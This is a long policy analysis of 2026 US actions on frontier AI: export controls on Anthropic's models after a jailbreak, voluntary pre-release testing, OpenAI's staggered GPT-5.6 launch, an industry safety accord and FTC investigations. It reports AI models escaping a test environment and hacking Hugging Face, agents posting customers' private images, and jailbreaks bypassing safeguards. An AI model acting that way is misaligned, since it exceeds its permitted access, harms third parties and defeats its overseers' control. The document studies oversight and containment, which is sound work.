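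Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. They imply that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

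Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the wording of the rules. In 2016, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it. A Fable 5 user gets even less than object code. This second argument applies only to foreign users inside the United States, because the exclusion is part of the deemed export rule.

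The government has three possible replies.

A rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable 5's ability this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and others do this to its models. *Harvard Law Review* responds that object code can also be reverse-engineered with enough patience, yet the rules exclude it. That is a fair legal point, although distillation is a more practical threat than the comparison suggests. A bigger problem for the government is that distillation takes a great many queries, so it could justify limits on suspicious bulk use but is a poor reason to cut off an ordinary user such as a lawyer in Toronto.

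Some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published before the June order, argues that export law covers information based on its content, regardless of who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and every model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were right. The tests concerned the State Department's arms rules, but the Commerce Department's definition of technology is similar. The article also argues that the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer.

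This is the government's best argument, because an answer clearly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter imposed controls on the models as a whole, without naming any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they related to. Ordinary outputs like a contract summary are not controlled technology. The argument would support an order to block or license certain kinds of answers, such as working attack code, but not a ban on all foreign use.

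The statute defines technology broadly enough to include intangible information, and Congress has accepted BIS's practice of treating some transfers inside the country as exports. A court reluctant to second-guess officials on national security might let BIS extend that practice to remote access. The three cloud opinions make that harder, because BIS would be using a private letter to abandon its published view.

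Anthropic had one further defence, an exception for widely disseminated software, which *Harvard Law Review* considers plausible. The defence looks weak for a hosted model, because the many people who could use Fable 5 had no way to obtain a copy.

On these arguments, the department has a strong case for controlling weights, including access to them by Anthropic's foreign staff. It has an arguable case for controlling particular outputs and a weak one for controlling ordinary use, which the June order mainly stopped.

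### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. It also argued that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to regulate something so important. It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement in the meantime.

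Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had a reasonable argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion's procedural claim was weaker, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short shutdown is hard to test in court because the developer has strong reasons to negotiate and a customer loses its reason to sue once the model is back. No ruling from this dispute prevents the department from sending another such letter.

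Members of Congress started asking questions before Legion sued. On June 18, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models could do the same things, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also asked who could restore access and whether other developers would receive similar letters, and requested a reply by June 26.

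Kessler testified in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for assessing models. He would not confirm or deny that the warning had come from Jassy. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

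### What the shutdown prevented

The security benefit depends on what attackers could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 that they could not do otherwise. Anthropic says they could do very little. It reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, which seems hard to reconcile with Kessler's reference to the same office.

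Mayer Brown's summary of press reports offers some evidence for the other side. It mentions previously unknown vulnerabilities and working attack code, which are more serious than the minor, known flaws Anthropic described in June. Outside tests do not settle the matter. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a British government simulation of a cyberattack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview completed in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is more capable, and neither model was Mythos 5.

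Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a deeper disagreement over whether officials should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's defence relies on the narrower test. The case for the broader test is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

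That argument is strong for weights, which anyone can keep copying once they leak, but weaker for a hosted model, because Anthropic could cut off access at any time and did so within hours. An attack or distillation that succeeded before the cutoff would be harder to undo.

The order is especially hard to justify for Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, while the few users of Mythos 5 were trusted partners who already had a less restricted model. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a much better reason for the order, but Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

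The clearest gains were the new classifier and Anthropic's promises to the government. The shutdown probably secured them if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act. But if Anthropic would have fixed the problem on request, the government could have achieved much the same result without a shutdown.

### What it cost

Krikorian argues that the order took a valuable tool away from the people who repair software. Firefox's developers had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had been patched.

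Those figures show how useful such models are, but they also suggest that the 18-day pause did limited damage. Most of the reported flaws had still not been fixed, and Krikorian himself says the real shortage is of people to sort and repair them. The selected American defenders had Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic's foreign employees were also shut out until June 26, and Rozenshtein had warned that a control covering them might exclude researchers needed to fix the problem.

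Ordinary customers lost Fable 5 without warning. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, though few can have depended on it as heavily as Legion said it did. Businesses also learned that a model built into their products could disappear in an evening.

The order also damaged confidence that the government would treat developers alike. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as vindication. None of this proves retaliation, but the government could do little to rebut the suspicion because it had published neither evidence nor a standard.

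Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) that the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue. He also warned against depriving American defenders of the best tools.

### A proportionate remedy

Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the developer would have to restrict access and keep better logs. A dangerous ability with bypassable safeguards would justify temporary limits. Only an acute threat would trigger an emergency order.

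Placing a jailbreak on that scale requires a way to measure it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first two scores would be low on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report and high on Sacks's account. An independent evaluator would have to do the scoring, since the developer has too much at stake.

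Anthropic eventually repaired the model by blocking one kind of request and sending it to an older model. On June 12, the government could have shown the company its evidence, set a short deadline for that repair, and threatened a shutdown if Anthropic missed it. Sacks maintains that officials did ask first. The dates the House members requested would show how much time officials gave Anthropic.

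Lutnick could also have kept the letter within section 744.22 by requiring a licence only for military intelligence users in the countries it covers. Anthropic could then have screened customers and blocked connections from those countries while everyone else kept access. A capable spy agency might still have got in through an American account, so this would have offered less protection than a complete shutdown. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could in future publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer would then face the same rule, though the dispute over whether access is an export would remain.

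Rasser wants Congress to create a new emergency power instead. A review agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim before imposing a temporary remedy, and 30 days to issue a written decision. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process. If Rasser's 72 hours had begun when the letter arrived, reviewers would have had until Monday evening, June 15, to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic said it had already made a first comparison, with GPT-5.5, on the Friday.

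## How does government testing before release work, and is it voluntary?

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its public release. Testing a model before release should catch problems sooner, and federal officials had been doing some such testing since 2024 under agreements that companies were free to refuse.

### From the first agreements to Mythos Preview

The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch, checking their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The institute could share its findings with a company but could not delay a launch.

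The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and kept the testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to an official notice that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited in a letter to the White House.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, but declined to sell it to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic chose this limit itself, and a testing agreement with CAISI would not have stopped a less cautious developer from selling a similar model to the public. The Center for American Progress names Mythos as the trigger for the June executive order.

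Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with a new model; the final version allows 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some people involved wanted to make testing mandatory. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, by then outside the White House, secured the shorter window and the voluntary status.

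### What the June order sets up

The order gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent agency, so the office with the testing agreements does not lead the new process. The White House text sets out these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack.
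2. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
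5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on October 1 and to everyone else in November, the government could have it from September 1. The order doesn't limit how long the model then stays with the partners before public release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later waited at that stage.

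The federal order does not define "trusted partners", and Latham & Watkins expects that the government may never disclose the hacking threshold. A developer has to ask whether its model meets that threshold. California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure a developer can work out for itself.

Section 3 of the order, which contains all of these provisions, ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under statutes. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the disclaimer and the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed ten days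 later. The controls are hard to reconcile with the spirit of the disclaimer, but they do not legally conflict with it.

Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court. If a review ran past 30 days, the developer could not end it by suing under the order.

### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

On June 25, with the voluntary framework still unfinished, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had spoken to Altman the day before, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

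OpenAI opened the preview the next day to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios described the government as having approved their participation, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. In Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI said that it sent names and the government gave feedback. Both accounts could describe the same practice, and they differ mostly in tone if OpenAI waited for the feedback before letting a customer in.

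OpenAI's own safety policy did not require the restriction. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the policy's "Critical" level for hacking. In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI also said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

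CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval to proceed (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

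Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, but he did not describe them, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). If the changes closed serious gaps in the safeguards, the delay of under two weeks was worthwhile. Nobody outside the talks can check whether they did, because neither side published the test results or a list of the changes.

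### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The administration's influence over partner lists began with Anthropic. Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted a list of partners from the licence requirement on Mythos 5, so the government's list had legal force for four days. OpenAI's preview began the same day, but its partner list was based on a government request.

In mid-July the practice began to look permanent. On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That Friday CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cybersecurity programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding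 who gets access to frontier AI* relayed the report, along with a White House official's reply that participation is "voluntary" and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

The official's reply does not fully address the report, which was about who gets early access to a model, not whether a company may release it. The June order created the clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and it has developers "collaborate" with the government on partner lists, but neither provision gives officials a veto. If CNBC's sources are right, officials have a veto only because the companies go along with it.

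There is a sensible case for some government check, because an intelligence agency may know things that an AI developer usually can't find out, such as that a foreign spy service has broken into a particular company or that a customer is a front. That would justify warning the developer about particular customers, but it is a weaker reason for making every customer wait for approval under unpublished criteria.

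### The framework that few people have seen

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials showed it to staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

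According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited access and detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part in the review instead of one office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form.

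This definition is looser than the one in the June order, which depends on hacking ability. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons. But what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time, so a model could drop out of the framework when a better one appeared, even though its hacking ability hadn't changed.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Three people familiar with the policy said it would focus on the top American products (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match those products, which makes the exemption less risky for now. But it applies to all open models, however capable, so one as good at hacking as Mythos would escape review. The case for testing such a model before release is stronger than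 for one a company can switch off, because its developer could never take it back. Officials told companies that they might add open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works. He is right to separate the two, because developers could use published tests to train a model to do well or badly on them, and adversaries could learn which skills worry the NSA. Disclosing the deadlines, the officials responsible and how to contest a decision would carry much less risk.

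Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The nonprofit Protect Democracy made its own request under the act and sued in early September to enforce it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

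### Licensing or cooperation?

When Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared for release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, since no statute or rule required OpenAI to wait.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration's steps together work like a licensing regime in practice. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" licensing regime.

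A licensing regime needs an approval that developers must wait for and a penalty for going ahead without it. There is good evidence that OpenAI waited. Altman called the preview "bad news" when he announced it and said the company had been planning an open launch.

The evidence of a penalty is less direct, but some of it comes from the administration. Kessler testified that BIS had tools to use on companies that ignored the voluntary process, which sounds like a warning. Sacks gave his account of the Fable 5 dispute to defend the export order, but if it is accurate, a company turned down a request and lost its product within days, which is close to what the critics describe.

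The evidence that OpenAI cooperated willingly is stronger than critics allow. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Fear of the same treatment therefore cannot explain why the talks began, though it may explain why OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked. Altman also told CNBC that the testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly. The process was reasonably quick, but without published rules it is hard to judge whether it was fair.

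The arrangement gives developers less security than a licence, which a company can usually rely on. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials approved Fable 5 before its launch. If that is correct, a developer can wait for the government to agree and still lose its model.

On balance, the critics are right about a small group of models in the summer of 2026. A company with a closed model about as good at hacking as Mythos could not safely launch it over the government's objection. That falls short of a general licensing system, because most models were outside the process. There is also no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. If a developer declined a request to delay and officials did nothing, that would be clearer evidence that the process is voluntary.

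The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse, such as a president giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that anything similar has happened. But it shows why publication matters, because under a secret process the Democrats might never learn they had been at a disadvantage.

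### What a hacking test leaves out

The June order's testing provisions mention only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not count as a covered frontier model. Biden's reporting rule had addressed biological risk by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

The gap is smaller than the order's text suggests. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so one that reaches the hacking threshold will often be strong in biology too. Once the government has access to such a model, the order does not bar testers from checking it for biological risks. CAISI can also test for these risks under its own agreements, as it did in 2024. The models most likely to go untested are specialized biological ones, whose developers may have no testing agreement.

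Loss of control is harder to cover with a benchmark of this kind, because testing how well a model hacks on request doesn't show whether it will hack unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between July 9 and July 13, according to Mitchell. Officials might have learned from a high score on the NSA's benchmark that such models could do serious damage if they got out, but not that the models would try to get out.

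The review can also come too late to prevent incidents during internal testing. The framework encourages companies to hand over models that are nearly ready for release, and by then a developer may have been running the model internally for months. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, started inside OpenAI's own testing environment. To reduce the risk of incidents like this, officials would need to look at how a company contains its models during development.

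In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended something similar, for a different reason. It wanted the government to review developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A model could score below the hacking threshold in June and above it in September with the same weights and better scaffolding, and a review before release would miss the change.

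### Do secret criteria favour large firms?

Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could help the largest companies entrench themselves. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

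The companies at the August meeting can plan their launch dates around the review, prepare for what testers will look at, and press officials to change a document that is still evolving. Smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of those conversations, according to Gold. But the meeting may have helped the invited companies less than this suggests, since two sources familiar with it told Mitchell that some people in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work.

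But the review falls on the largest firms, which may have to delay a product. A small company with an ordinary model has nothing to submit, and developers of open models are exempt. Some of those exempt developers have influence too. Nvidia is one of the biggest in the United States, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the August meeting.

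Companies just behind the leaders have the most to lose from the secrecy. Suppose a startup is training a closed model that may turn out nearly as good at hacking as Mythos, and its investors want a launch date. The June order lets the startup ask the government whether the model will qualify, but the startup doesn't know the threshold or how long an answer will take. OpenAI could keep its own experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6, but a company with 40 employees might struggle to spare one.

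## Can Washington enforce the safety promises AI companies make?

The government's testing framework is voluntary, and so is the accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. No law requires the signatories to keep it. But a company that misleads customers or investors about its safety work can break laws that long predate frontier AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating several developers since the summer.

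### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to let internal and outside teams attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model could and could not do, study AI's effects on society, and apply AI to problems such as disease. The pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market.

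The companies set no deadlines for their commitments and accepted no penalties for breaking them. They said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so the change of president did not end them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

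The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its model weights. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But outsiders can't distinguish a company that kept its promise privately from one that ignored it, and nobody in government had the job of finding out.

### What the six companies promised in 2026

The new agreement is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for SpaceX as head of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four parts. The companies agreed on dates for these parts at a December 3 meeting with the SI Force, the White House task force.

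| Part of the accord | What each company should do | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use; keep them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by December 31; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
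| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord covers less than the 2023 commitments. It includes no pledge to publish what a model can do or to protect model weights from theft. It is better on loss of control, because the companies promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems, a danger the 2023 commitments barely addressed. It also makes specific people at each company responsible for checking, which the 2023 commitments did not.

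Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people expect of self-regulation. In the Cato Institute commentary *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The record from 2023 is more mixed than Khan's verdict. Companies did a fair amount of what they had promised, but they did the least in the areas that were hardest for outsiders to see.

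### The outside auditor

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor. Public companies also pay the accountants who check their books, but a federal board sets standards for those accountants and inspects their work. Safety auditors under the accord have no such overseer, and the published terms do not define how independent an auditor must be. A firm that earns most of its income from one AI developer could probably qualify.

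The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is to assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a developer's standard requires staff to review 5% of the records its AI agents leave behind, and staff do so, the auditor can give the company a clean report even though nobody has looked at the other 95%. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company largely decides what its auditor will measure it against. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could narrow the differences between their internal ones.

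The published terms don't give the auditor a right to see particular records or test a model directly. An auditor can confirm that a monitoring system exists by reading policies and interviewing managers, but to find out whether it works, the auditor would need records of real runs and, ideally, permission to stage a fake escape and see whether anyone notices. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A pilot with Google, in which the company could not see the evaluator's prompts, showed that a developer can allow outside testing without controlling it.

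The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The federal accord should produce audits sooner, but the public may never learn the results.

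### What happens if a company misses a date

A company that has no auditor on January 1 will not have broken any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The December dates did not add an enforcement mechanism. The board pledge is weaker still, because companies commit only to "aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies also have no date for fully implementing the technical controls.

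Officials could still put pressure on a company that ignored the accord, because the SI Force's members hold power elsewhere in government. When Trump announced the task force, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were to take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). After the export order against Anthropic in June, a developer would be unwise to assume that officials will never use their other powers. But whether they use them depends on politics, and an administration that likes a company can overlook a missed deadline.

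A company would face more legal risk for lying about compliance than for failing to comply. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the executive branch on a matter within its jurisdiction. Prosecutors could use that law if an executive told the SI Force that an auditor had started work when the company had not hired one, but not if the executive honestly admitted the delay.

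### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a claim, or left out something that made its other claims misleading.
2. The claim or omission was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer chose or did.

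The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, adds that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

The auditor pledge shows how this could work. Suppose a developer hires an auditor on December 30 and, before the auditor begins work, tells business customers on its website, "An independent auditor verifies that our safety controls work." The developer has kept the accord, because it promised only to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but it has probably broken section 5. A hospital choosing an AI agent to handle patient records would reasonably take the present-tense claim to mean that an audit had taken place, and might well pick another product if it knew otherwise. The developer also had no audit results to support the claim.

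The case is much weaker if the developer advertises nothing and misses the December date. A promise about the future is not false because the company later fails to keep it. The FTC would have to show that the developer misled people when it signed, for instance because it never planned to hire an auditor, or that it kept repeating the promise after giving up on it. The developer could also argue that it made the pledge to the president, not its customers. That argument might fail, since Trump published the document and described it to reporters as "a form of protection", but no court has ruled on a closely similar case.

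The FTC has long experience enforcing similar promises about cybersecurity. Messieh (2024), in *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, counted 47 FTC cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. The agency has often compared what a company told customers about protecting their data with what it did. An AI company's claim that "our agents run in isolated environments" is the same sort of claim as "we encrypt your data", and investigators can check both.

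However, deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can't be caught breaking promises they never made. A developer worried about section 5 might replace a specific statement about its safety tests with a sentence about taking safety seriously, which is too vague to prove false. Most of the companies that scored zero on weight security in the 2025 study had made no promise specific enough for the FTC to enforce.

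The FTC can enforce the ban on unfair practices even when a company has made no promise. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The ban could apply to a developer whose agents posted customers' private images on outside websites, as OpenAI's did. It is harder to apply to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The FTC has accepted that a significant risk of concrete harm can count as injury, but speculation about future models cannot.

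### The FTC's investigation

On September 30, the day after the accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Officials say the inquiry began before OpenAI's July disclosure, which suggests that neither the accord nor the summer's reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems prompted it.

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.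 Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

Unlike the accord, these demands let investigators compare what a company's engineers knew in May with what its sales staff told customers in June. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it.

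The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had examined the Hugging Face break-in. That could make developers more nervous about inviting auditors, because the FTC could demand the auditors' written criticisms. But refusing outside review would not protect developers much, since the FTC can also demand their own records.

### What the FTC cannot do

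The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can order the company to stop, often under terms that last 20 years, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to make companies repay customers.

An FTC order has to be specific to hold up in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" data security program but didn't define "reasonable". An order to keep AI agents "safely contained" could fail for the same reason. It would be easier to defend an order that required a developer to disconnect test machines from the internet and confirm they were offline before each run.

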